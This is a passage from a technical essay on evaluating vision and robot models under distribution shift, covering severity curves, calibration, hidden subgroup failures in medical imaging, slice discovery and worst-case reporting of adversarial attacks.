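The relative change also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or errors. If accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, the relative drop in accuracy is about 1%, but the error rate doubles.

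The evaluator needs only the result under the shift to decide whether a system meets its minimum. The two drops help explain a poor result. A large drop suggests the shift is the problem, while a small one suggests the model was already weak. The report should print both drops next to the two results used to calculate them.

### Severity curves

A result at one severity of shift can be a poor guide to results at others. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* found that neural networks' robustness can be inconsistent across severities, and that even a very small shift can affect CLIP's performance on a new task.

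Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built a benchmark in which severity can vary continuously. They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 kinds of object. For each kind of object and each shift, they trained a small LoRA add-on that pushes the picture towards heavy snow, for example, or a cartoon style. If the generator's weights are $\theta$ and the add-on's are $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$, the combined weights are

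$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

Raising $s$ adds more snow. The add-on stays off for the first quarter of generation, which helps the object keep its shape. The finished dataset covers 14 shifts and has about 192,000 images.

This lets the researchers find a classifier's failure point for each picture, which is the lowest severity at which it gives the wrong label. If $X(s)$ is the picture at severity $s$, $f$ is the classifier and $c$ is the correct label, the failure point is

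$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}$$

Under snow, failures built up gradually as severity increased. Under the cartoon style, most occurred at about $s = 1.5$, possibly because the classifiers began to predict "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other designs at low severity but worse at high severity. Testing at only one level could have favored either the transformer or the other designs, depending on the level. Dünkel and colleagues encourage researchers to report accuracy at several severities instead of a single aggregate.

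The image generator sometimes produces a picture that no longer shows the right object. The researchers filtered the images, but a user study found that about 1% of the remaining ones were still wrong. The generator's biases can also introduce changes other than the intended shift. The severity scale has no physical unit, so a carmaker can't convert $s = 2$ into visibility in metres. The benchmark can show that a model tends to fail suddenly, but the carmaker still needs images of fog with measured visibility to find the visibility at which its own detector fails.

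A failure point also marks only the first error. Models sometimes do better at a higher severity than at a lower one, as the glass blur results in VLM-RobustBench showed, so the report should include the whole curve.

Chen and colleagues' results show why the shape of the curve matters. For each model, the table gives the share of its clean success rate that it kept at three severities.

| Model and disturbance | Mild (%) | Medium (%) | Strong (%) |
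|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, motion blur | 60.5 | 28.6 | 2.2 |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | About 68 | About 68 | About 68 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, irrelevant instructions added | 0.5 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

OpenVLA-OFT gets steadily worse as motion blur increases, so an operator could in principle limit how much blur the robot may work in. The limit would have to be below the mildest level tested, where the model had already lost 40% of its successes. TBD-VLA loses about a third of its successes under mild blur but almost nothing more as the blur gets stronger, so restricting it to mild blur would achieve little. With irrelevant instructions, OpenVLA-OFT fails almost every time even at the mildest level, so its developers need to fix the problem or keep such instructions away from the robot.

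If a curve drops suddenly between two levels, the evaluator should test more levels between them and set the limit of the operating domain well short of the drop.

### The mixture behind an overall score

Ranking models by their average success across many shifts can give a different order from ranking them by success in ordinary conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot models, including FastWAM and π0.5. In ordinary conditions, FastWAM succeeded 97.8% of the time and π0.5 93.3%. Under shifts that began while the robot was working, π0.5 did better on average, succeeding 73.8% of the time compared with 70.1% for FastWAM. The results for each kind of shift explain this reversal.

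| Kind of shift during the task | Number of shifts | FastWAM (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task conditions, such as a moved object or a blocked path | 6 | 43.6 | 60.5 |
| Environment | 3 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| Observation | 4 | 90.7 | 86.6 |
| Execution | 3 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Robot state | 3 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| Language | 1 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| All | 20 | 70.1 | 73.8 |

The first row accounts for π0.5's lead. Over the other 14 shifts, FastWAM averages about 81.5% and π0.5 about 79.6%. A buyer whose robot works with objects that stay put might therefore prefer FastWAM, despite its lower overall score.

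Results also depend on when a shift begins. Another model, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the camera changed before the task started and in 60.8% when it changed partway through. When the receiving object's position changed instead, the model did better if the change came before the task (56.7%) than during it (29.2%). Each condition's description should therefore state when the shift begins.

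One row per shift can also miss failures that occur only in combination. FastWAM succeeded in 80.3% of runs under one shift and 83.7% under another, but in only 11.7% under both. This is far below the roughly 67% expected if the two shifts caused failures independently. The other four models tested on the pair also fell to between 11% and 13%. Results this similar could mean that the models share a weakness, or that the combination made most of the eight test tasks impossible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes six rounds of human checks on its individual shifts. An evaluator who adds rows for likely combinations, such as fog at night, should check those in the same way.

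Chen and colleagues recommend an order for reporting such results. A report should first give clean and shifted success under the same test procedure, so that readers can see the absolute loss. It should then give the share of clean success that the model kept, alongside the clean figure. Next, it should break the results down by part of the system and by individual disturbance, so that developers can see what to fix. It should end with severity curves, which show whether a failure is already present at the mildest level or develops as the disturbance gets stronger.

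*LIBERO-MOR* notes that "the overall benchmark score summarizes a specified test mixture". Ten of its 22 disturbances affect vision and only two affect the physical scene, so vision has 45% of the weight and the scene has 9%. Delayed commands are a single disturbance with less than 5% of the weight, but an operator with an unreliable wireless network would want to give them much more.

This order suits researchers comparing and improving models. For a release decision, the report also needs a column with each condition's minimum result, placed next to the shifted result.

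### Confidence under shift

Accuracy doesn't show whether a system is more hesitant when it is more likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. For $N$ predictions in $B$ bins,

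$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

where $S_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$. Suppose a model labels 100 images. It is 95% confident about 60 of them and gets 90% of those right, and it is 70% confident about the other 40 and gets half of those right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues measured this for 16 encoders on satellite and aerial images. They froze each encoder, trained a simple classifier on top of it, and then added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities. The table shows two of the encoders and two group averages.

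| Encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean ECE | ECE under cloud, level 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 83.5 | 0.064 | 0.09 |
| TerraMind | 86.9 | 0.027 | 0.51 |
| Average, trained on satellite or aerial images | 84.7 | 0.034 | 0.40 |
| Average, trained on ordinary photographs | 83.9 | 0.038 | 0.24 |

Swin-Tiny had the worst calibration of the 16 encoders on clean images and the best under this level of cloud. Across the encoders, the rank correlation between clean and cloudy ECE was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. ECE on clean images is therefore almost no help in choosing an encoder for cloudy ones.

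Nearly all the models became overconfident as the shifts grew stronger. This matters when the specification lets a system refuse difficult cases, as it did for the MRI assistant. A refusal rule based on confidence works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The researchers tried refusing the 10% of images each model was least confident about. The gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the shifts grew stronger, because the models were confident about many of their errors.

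Temperature scaling, a standard correction, didn't help. It divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant, usually fitted on clean images. Under the same level of cloud, the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

A model that is right 20% of the time and always 20% confident has an ECE of zero, though it would be useless for most purposes. The report should therefore show ECE beside accuracy in each condition, and average confidence minus accuracy, which shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. This study used synthetic clouds and frozen encoders, so fine-tuned systems may behave differently.

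### Stability without labels

An evaluator may have thousands of images from a new camera but no correct labels for them. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much an encoder's output changes when software alters an image. They treat the output, called an embedding, as a point in space. The encoders they study scale each embedding to lie on a sphere of radius 1.

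To calculate their measure, DivergenceRadius, the evaluator takes one image and applies one kind of change, such as JPEG compression, at several strengths. Each version gives a point on the sphere. DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the points:

$$R(f,x) = \min_{\text{centre } z}\ \max_{k}\ \lVert f(P(x,k)) - z \rVert$$

Here $P(x,k)$ is image $x$ altered at strength $k$, and $f$ is the encoder. A value of 0 means the embedding didn't change, and the maximum is 1. Five evenly spaced strengths were enough for a good estimate.

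No encoder is the most stable under every shift by this measure, where a smaller radius means greater stability. Under JPEG compression, DINOv2 had an average radius of 0.038 on ImageNet, compared with 0.084 for a CLIP model of the same size. CLIP was more stable under defocus blur, at 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINOv2.

Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy on altered images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. They fitted a line on half of their labelled images and used it to predict accuracy on the other half, with small errors. Measuring the radius requires no labels, but converting it into an accuracy does. A line fitted on photographs of everyday objects also may not hold for X-rays.

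A stable embedding can also be wrong. An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would have a perfect radius of 0 but couldn't tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Lehmann and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real encoders. By a different measure of stability, encoders trained on satellite or aerial images changed less under corruption than those trained on ordinary photographs, but they lost just as much useful information and made more confident errors. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, was stable without being especially overconfident, so stability doesn't always lead to overconfidence.

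DivergenceRadius is most useful for deciding what to label first. If the embeddings of a hospital's images move far more under blur than under compression, the evaluator can start by labelling blurred images. But DivergenceRadius can't replace a result in the table, and it can't measure the difference between two hospitals, because one hospital's images aren't made by altering the other's in software.

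### A short summary, fixed in advance

Few people will read a table with dozens of rows, and anyone can quote the rows that suit them. *LIBERO-MOR* tests each of seven models under 66 combinations of disturbance and severity. FastWAM has higher success than π0.5 in ordinary conditions and leads it in three of six kinds of runtime shift, but π0.5 has the higher overall score under those shifts. Each model's developers could truthfully advertise only the results that favor them. A single agreed score would at least prevent that selection.

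A short summary can do the same if the evaluator chooses its contents before testing and always prints it beside the full table. Navarro and colleagues propose two summary numbers, quality and stability. Quality compares a model's errors with those of the simple baseline, and stability compares them with the model's own errors when it is trained and tested without a deliberate shift. The two measures ranked the models in almost opposite orders, so either one alone would have been misleading. Even together they can hide what matters for safety, because collisions are only one of the five error measures they average. AutoBot had the lowest collision rate but came last on stability.

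For a release decision, it is better to base the summary on the minimum results. Suppose a new pedestrian detector finds 97% of pedestrians in clear daylight, 98% in rain, 97% in low sun, 99.6% on unlit roads at night and 97% in fog. Under the carmaker's illustrative specification, a four-line summary for these conditions would be:

- **Overall result:** 97.3% of pedestrians found, weighted by how often each condition occurs.
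- **Minimums met:** three out of five.
- **Worst result compared with its minimum:** fog, with 3% of pedestrians missed and 0.5% allowed.
- **Expected harm per encounter:** 0.040.

The specification allows expected harm of up to 0.05 in each condition. The average is below that limit, but expected harm in fog is 0.30, six times the limit. A carmaker that saw only the first and last lines might release the detector for use in fog. The third line should also give the number of test cases and an uncertainty interval, because the worst of many results is partly due to bad luck.

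People can still quote a favourable row, but a reader who checks the report will immediately see the condition in which the system did worst. The evaluator should also publish the full list of planned tests in advance, so that nobody can leave out a bad result unnoticed. Chen and colleagues similarly used a fixed list of 13,200 disturbed runs for each model, which lets an outsider check whether any are missing.

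## Finding the subgroups where the model fails

A table of results can include only the conditions someone thought to list. Fog, blur and a tilted camera are easy to list because they visibly change the image. Many other failures depend on what a clear image shows or where it came from, and test images often lack the labels an evaluator would need to group them by those factors.

### Hidden stratification

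The best-known example involves collapsed lungs, which doctors usually treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain shows up on the patient's later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. In the test set, 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung already showed a drain.

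A radiologist looked through the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled the drains and measured the model's AUC separately for collapsed lungs with and without one. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

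| X-rays with a collapsed lung | AUC | Share of the model's alarms that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60 |

An untreated collapsed lung can kill, but patients with a drain are usually out of danger, and their doctors already know about the lung. A hospital that wants software to spot new cases should judge this model by the 0.77 it scored on patients without a drain, because new cases won't have one yet.

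Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may perform differently. They also found its effects in a much better model, a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The detector caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total, so they barely affected the overall figure, although they are probably the ones where a doctor most needs help.

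They describe three ways to look for such subsets. An expert can list the subclasses in advance and label the test images accordingly, but this finds only the subclasses the expert thinks of. Someone can review the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare one. Software can also search for groups with many errors for a person to review.

### Worst-group accuracy

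Once the images have group labels, the simplest summary is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst. If $G$ is the set of groups, $n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$, and $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer for an image whose correct label is $y_i$, then

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g \in G}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Researchers have often studied subgroup failures on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can often classify the bird from the background alone. Errors concentrate in pictures of waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

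| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds over land | 700 | 693 | 99 |
| Waterbirds over water | 200 | 194 | 97 |
| Landbirds over water | 60 | 48 | 80 |
| Waterbirds over land | 40 | 24 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 959 | 95.9 |

Average accuracy is 95.9%, and worst-group accuracy is 60%. A model that classified birds by the background alone would still average 90% on this test, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

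The Waterbirds benchmark is now so easy that good methods score about the same on it. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used four methods to find the groups where a classifier failed, then retrained the classifier with each method's results. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was between 88.9% and 90.4% for all four. *UNBOX* (2026) reports 88.6% for a method that has access only to the classifier's output probabilities.

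WILDS, a later collection of datasets, covers shifts that arise in real use. The satellite images and breast tissue slides that Miller and colleagues tested come from it. The satellite test scores a model by its accuracy in the region of the world where it is least accurate. The tissue test uses slides from a new hospital, where models that had looked equally good at familiar hospitals differed widely.

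### PathoROB

A model can fail at a new hospital partly because laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves traces in their slides. These differences have no medical meaning, but an encoder trained on millions of slides can learn them along with the biology.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025; journal version in *Nature Communications*, June 2026) introduced a benchmark called PathoROB to measure how far this happens. Its four datasets contain about 100,000 small patches of tissue from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue. The researchers balanced the datasets to compare the effect of the hospital with that of the biology.

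The first test was whether a simple classifier could identify the hospital from an encoder's output alone. It succeeded 88% to 98% of the time across 20 foundation models, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work.

This shows that the information is present, but not how much it matters relative to the biology. The robustness index addresses that by looking at each patch's nearest neighbours, the patches to which the encoder gives the most similar outputs. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced the first version. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) gives the formula. Among the $k$ nearest neighbours of patch $i$, let $B_i$ be the number that belong to the same biological class and $H_i$ the number that come from the same hospital.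 For $n$ patches, the index is

$$RI_k = \frac{B_1 + B_2 + \dots + B_n}{H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_n}$$

Suppose that, on average, 15 of a patch's 25 nearest neighbours show the same kind of tissue and 20 come from the same hospital. The index is then 15/20 = 0.75, so the hospital influences the encoder's output more than the biology does. Only one of the ten models in the original study, Virchow2, scored above 1.

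The ratio also depends on the dataset. With two equally common classes and five equally common hospitals, an encoder with random outputs would score 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Scores can therefore be compared only on the same data, and they are easiest to interpret on balanced datasets with as many classes as hospitals.

PathoROB puts the index on a different scale. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in PathoROB scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on that scale, and none was fully robust. Phikon-v2 arranged one set of lymph-node patches mainly by hospital, while Virchow2 arranged them mainly by whether they showed a tumour and only secondarily by hospital.

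Kömen and colleagues then tested how robustness affects diagnosis, using classification of patches and whole slides, retrieval of similar cases, and clustering. They found that encoders with poor robustness can cause major diagnostic errors. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

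An encoder that records the hospital can cause such errors when the hospital predicts the diagnosis in the training data, for example because one hospital supplied most of the cancers. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) varied the strength of this link and found that accuracy on whole slides fell consistently as the link grew stronger. Two encoders trained on images with text, CONCH and KEEP, stayed accurate on breast cancer slides even when the link was strong. A hospital group that fine-tunes a pathology encoder can therefore reduce the risk by balancing diagnoses across its sites.

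Developers can also correct for differences between hospitals after training, either by making the stain colours more uniform or by removing the hospital's signal from the encoder's output. Even together, these corrections didn't eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

PathoROB would probably rank models in a similar order if it used different slides. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models with a related measure on three benchmarks and found similar orders on each, with correlations of about 0.90. But developers are also starting to aim for high PathoROB scores. Aignostics, a company that helped create PathoROB, uses its results to promote its own model, and other developers now publish their scores too. If a developer trained a model for the benchmark, a high score is weaker evidence of how the model will perform at a hospital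 outside the benchmark's 34 centres.

### Does a larger model help?

BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more varied data did best on PathoROB, along with models trained on both images and text. But in July 2026, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared 12 pathology foundation models and two older networks on four datasets and found that the largest model was not the safest choice.

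They first applied 11 kinds of image change, such as altered stain colours, blur and compression, and searched each permitted range for the setting that hurt the model most. Robustness improved modestly from small to medium-sized models, then levelled off at roughly 300 to 600 million parameters. Models with more than a billion parameters did no better and sometimes worse.

Yajnik and colleagues also tested each model on images unlike those its classifier had learned from. They grouped the images in each class into five clusters by similarity and held out whole clusters for testing, whereas the usual random split produces test images that closely resemble the training images. AUC fell by an average of 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another, where the random split had put images from the same patients in both training and testing. The best medium-sized and large models lost about 0.07, and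 some of the smaller or older ones lost up to 0.36. The correlation between model size and AUC was only 0.22 and could be due to chance.

The evidence is also mixed on whether models trained on more data are more robust. PathoROB's robustness scores correlated with the amount of training data (0.69), but *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) found that models trained on over 100 million image tiles were no better at matching similar tissue across sources than models trained on far fewer.

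Phikon-v2 shows why a buyer needs both kinds of test. It was consistently among the most robust models when Yajnik and colleagues altered the images, but it is also the model that arranged lymph-node patches by hospital. A laboratory that tested it only with blur and altered stains would have missed its main weakness.

### Looking for groups nobody labelled

PathoROB's researchers knew which hospital each patch came from. When nobody has recorded the relevant fact, an evaluator can use slice discovery, a family of methods that search for groups of similar images with many errors. A typical search has four steps:

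1. Run the test images through an encoder, so that similar images get similar outputs.
2. Cluster the images, taking into account the model's errors or predictions as well as the encoder's output.
3. Look at the clusters with the most errors and describe what their images share, such as "no chest drain".
4. Collect new images that fit the description and measure the model's accuracy on them.

Even simple clustering can reveal a subgroup where the model fails. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied a standard clustering method to the X-rays of collapsed lungs. Only 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Someone comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing this difference. On a collection of bone X-rays, however, the same method failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

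The last step is needed because the cluster's own error rate can be too high, since the search selects images partly because the model got them wrong. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is 90% accurate on zebras with people. A search might return only the 10% it got wrong, which would suggest that the model always fails on such pictures. Testing the model on fresh pictures of zebras with people would show the true error rate.

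Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, compared slice discovery with the usual practice of grouping patients by recorded facts such as age and sex. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, each linked to the disease in the training data, and treated only one as known. Grouping by the known mark missed the much larger performance gap caused by the other, a fake hospital tag, but a slice discovery method found it without access to either label.

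On unaltered chest X-rays, accuracy was about 90% in most of the discovered groups but below 60% in some. None of the 20 recorded attributes revealed groups that weak. The weak groups didn't correspond to age, sex or ethnicity, so a hospital that checked only those would have found nothing alarming.

Their most dramatic result, a group of skin photographs on which the model was only 5% accurate, needs more caution. The group contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the model must have classified at least 680 of the harmless lesions as malignant. The search grouped images partly by the model's predictions, so it may just have collected lesions that the model flagged as cancer. When cancer is rare, most of those will be false alarms, even if the lesions have little else in common.

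Slice discovery also works only if the encoder's output contains information about the cause of the failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as how a machine acquired the image. Clustering can't separate images by a property that the encoder has discarded. The pathology results show that encoders often retain a lot of this information, but an evaluator can't assume that a given encoder does.

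### How often slice discovery works

Researchers test these methods by planting failures in a model and checking whether the search finds them. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark with three kinds of planted failure, caused by a misleading correlation in the training data, too few training images of a group, or wrong labels. The paper measures precision@10, the share of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered group that belong to the planted one.

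Plumb and colleagues had earlier measured false alarms directly. They trained models on simple synthetic pictures, so they knew every failure that existed, and calculated the share of reported groups that matched none of them. They then planted failures in models trained on real photographs, but couldn't calculate false alarms there because such models may have other, unknown failures. The table combines both studies, with all figures in percent.

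| Method | Failures found, synthetic pictures | False alarms, synthetic pictures | Failures found, real photographs | Precision@10: misleading link | Precision@10: rare group | Precision@10: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43 | 3 | 9 | | | |
| Spotlight | 79 | 9 | 14 | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 64 | 7 | 38 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 88 | 2 | 48 | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
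| MCSD | | | | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

The best method in Plumb and colleagues' study found fewer than half of the planted failures on real photographs, even with a more lenient standard for what counted as found. All the methods did worse when a model had several failures, as real models probably do. In Yu and colleagues' tests, about four or five of the top ten images from the best method didn't belong to the planted group.

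PlaneSpot came first in the study by Plumb and colleagues, who invented it, and last in the study by Yu and colleagues, whose own method, MCSD, came first. The studies also used different benchmarks, but a buyer shouldn't rely on one method just because its developers found it to be the best.

Newer methods use language models to describe possible failures. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a language model suggests descriptions such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits them. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves.

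In a test on real failures of object detectors, which experts had sorted into 21 groups, the method proposed 102 groups. Of these, 74% matched one of the experts' groups, and the method recovered 90% of the experts' groups. HiBug2, an older method that combines short tags, proposed 3,666 groups. It recovered 71% of the experts' groups, but only 36% of its proposals matched any of them. A person checking every proposal would therefore have to review about 2,350 false alarms from HiBug2, compared with about 27 from the newer method.

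These results are probably optimistic. Zhang and colleagues removed all errors that fell outside the experts' groups, but real test data would still contain such errors. They also used the same language model to propose descriptions for their method and to judge whether the groups matched.

A search that finds no failing subgroups is weak evidence that the model has none. Slice discovery is better at suggesting possible failures, each of which still needs to be checked on new images. It also can't find failures on kinds of patients or scenes that are missing from the test data.

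### Choosing how finely to divide

If the groups are too coarse, a group's average score can hide a subgroup where the model fails. "Patients with a collapsed lung" was too coarse because it combined treated and untreated patients. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar problem in *AVA-Bench* when they tested how well vision encoders locate objects. The encoders performed about equally well on large objects, and some scored poorly overall mainly because of small ones. A carmaker that grouped its results only by type of object might not notice that its detector performs poorly on distant pedestrians.

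Finer subgroups soon contain too few images to measure performance reliably. If a hospital group divides 12,000 test images by five hospitals, four scanners, two sexes, five age bands and three tissue types, it gets 600 subgroups averaging 20 images each. If a tenth of the images show cancer, each subgroup has about two cancers, so missing one would halve the measured detection rate. The lowest of the 600 detection rates would mostly reflect bad luck.

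A sensible compromise is to start with single attributes from the specification and combine attributes only when there is a specific reason to expect failures, such as a known hazard (dark clothing at night, for example) or a weakness suggested by slice discovery. If the images lack the necessary labels, a model can supply them. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models Along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses foundation models to label images along dimensions that safety experts can choose. These labels will contain errors, so a person should check a sample.

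For a disease detector, the evaluator should count the diseased images in each group, not just the total. The report should list any group with too few as untested, because leaving it out would suggest the model had passed on that group.

### What is lost by aiming at the worst group

A developer who has found a weak group can train the model to do better on it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. A method called GroupDRO minimises the loss in whichever group is worst. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$ for a model with weights $\theta$, and $p_g$ is the group's share of the data, the two aims are

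$$\min_\theta \sum_{g} p_g\,L_g(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

Zhang and colleagues used a version of GroupDRO to retrain a detector that struggled with partly hidden bicycles. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. With ordinary further training on bicycle pictures, it reached only 28.6. These figures cover only bicycles, so a carmaker would still need to check whether the detector had become worse at finding pedestrians.

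Plumb and colleagues cite research showing that fixing one weakness often makes a model worse on other groups. If nobody has labelled those groups, the developer won't see the decline.

The second aim also leaves out accuracy in every group but the worst. For example, one model might have accuracies of 72%, 73%, 74% and 75% on four groups of equal size, while another has 70%, 96%, 97% and 98%. Judged by worst-group accuracy alone, the first model is better, although it is two points ahead in one group and 23 points behind in each of the others. If the specification requires at least 70% in every group, both models pass, and the second makes far fewer errors.

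A group may also have the lowest score because its labels are wrong. In the bone X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the model did worst on worn joints, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.91 overall. But the original labels marked only 60% of the X-rays with worn joints as abnormal. Training more on that group would have taught the model to repeat the mistakes. An evaluator should have someone check the worst group's labels before a developer tries to improve the model's performance on it.

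It is usually better to treat performance on the worst group as a constraint. The developer sets a minimum score for every group, rejects any model that falls short in one, and chooses the remaining model with the lowest expected harm. After each attempt to fix a group, the evaluator should repeat the tests on all the others.

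## Measuring the worst case under attack

Fog and new scanners cause failures by accident, so an evaluator can reasonably ask how often each occurs. An attacker chooses the conditions after learning which ones make the model fail. No fixed set of frequencies describes that choice, so an average over attacks has no clear meaning.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of ordinary images wrong, and three attacks raise its error rate to 3%, 11% and 99%. The average error rate under attack is about 38%. But an attacker who has all three will use the last one, and the classifier will then fail on nearly every image. If the tester added ten more weak attacks with a 3% error rate, the average would fall to 11%, even though the classifier would be just as easy to fool.

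Searching for the worst case can be worthwhile even when nobody is likely to attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search might find it quickly.

### Three ways to report several attacks

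The three error rates above come from *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), which compares three ways of reporting such results. The first lists the error rate under each attack. One successful attack is enough to break a defence, but researchers often use such a list to argue that a defence is strong because it withstands most of the attacks.

The second way is to report the highest error rate in the list, here 99%. This assumes the attacker tries every attack and then uses the most effective one on all images. This figure can still understate the worst-case error, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

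The third way is to take the worst result for each image and only then calculate the error rate. Goodfellow illustrates the difference with two images and two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Best attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Image 2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Error rate | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The highest error rate for any single attack is 50%, but an attacker who can choose a different attack for each image succeeds every time.

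The same rule gives robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after every attack. Let $f$ be the model, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attacks, $a(x_i)$ image $i$ after attack $a$, and $y_i$ its correct label. For $N$ images,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i]}_{\text{worst case for each image}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i]}_{\text{strongest single attack}}$$

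If an image counts as an error when any attack in a set fools the model, the error rate can be almost 100 percentage points higher than it is for any single attack. For example, if each of 100 attacks fools the model on only one of 100 images, and each on a different image, the error rate is 1% for every attack alone and 100% for all of them together.

Real gaps are usually much smaller. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image figure but concede that the strongest single attack often comes very close to it. The per-image figure takes almost no extra work, though, because the tester has already run the attacks and only needs to keep the result for each image.

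Some attackers can't choose an attack for each image. Someone who prints a patch on a T-shirt has to choose one pattern before knowing the camera angle or lighting. Goodfellow mentions other limits, such as too little time to try many attacks, or a service that bans accounts for suspicious behaviour. An attacker with a private copy of the model can avoid the ban by testing on the copy first. Where such limits hold, the per-image figure overstates the danger from the attacks on the list, which is usually safer than understating it.

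### AutoAttack

The best-known use of the per-image rule is AutoAttack, a standard test for image classifiers introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so people testing a defence can't weaken the test by tuning it badly. Three use the model's internals, and the fourth uses only its output scores. The model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four.

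Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that always give the same answer to the same image, most of them from recent papers on defences. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two of the models on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its brightness range.

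| | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four, worst case for each image | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with very uneven results | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
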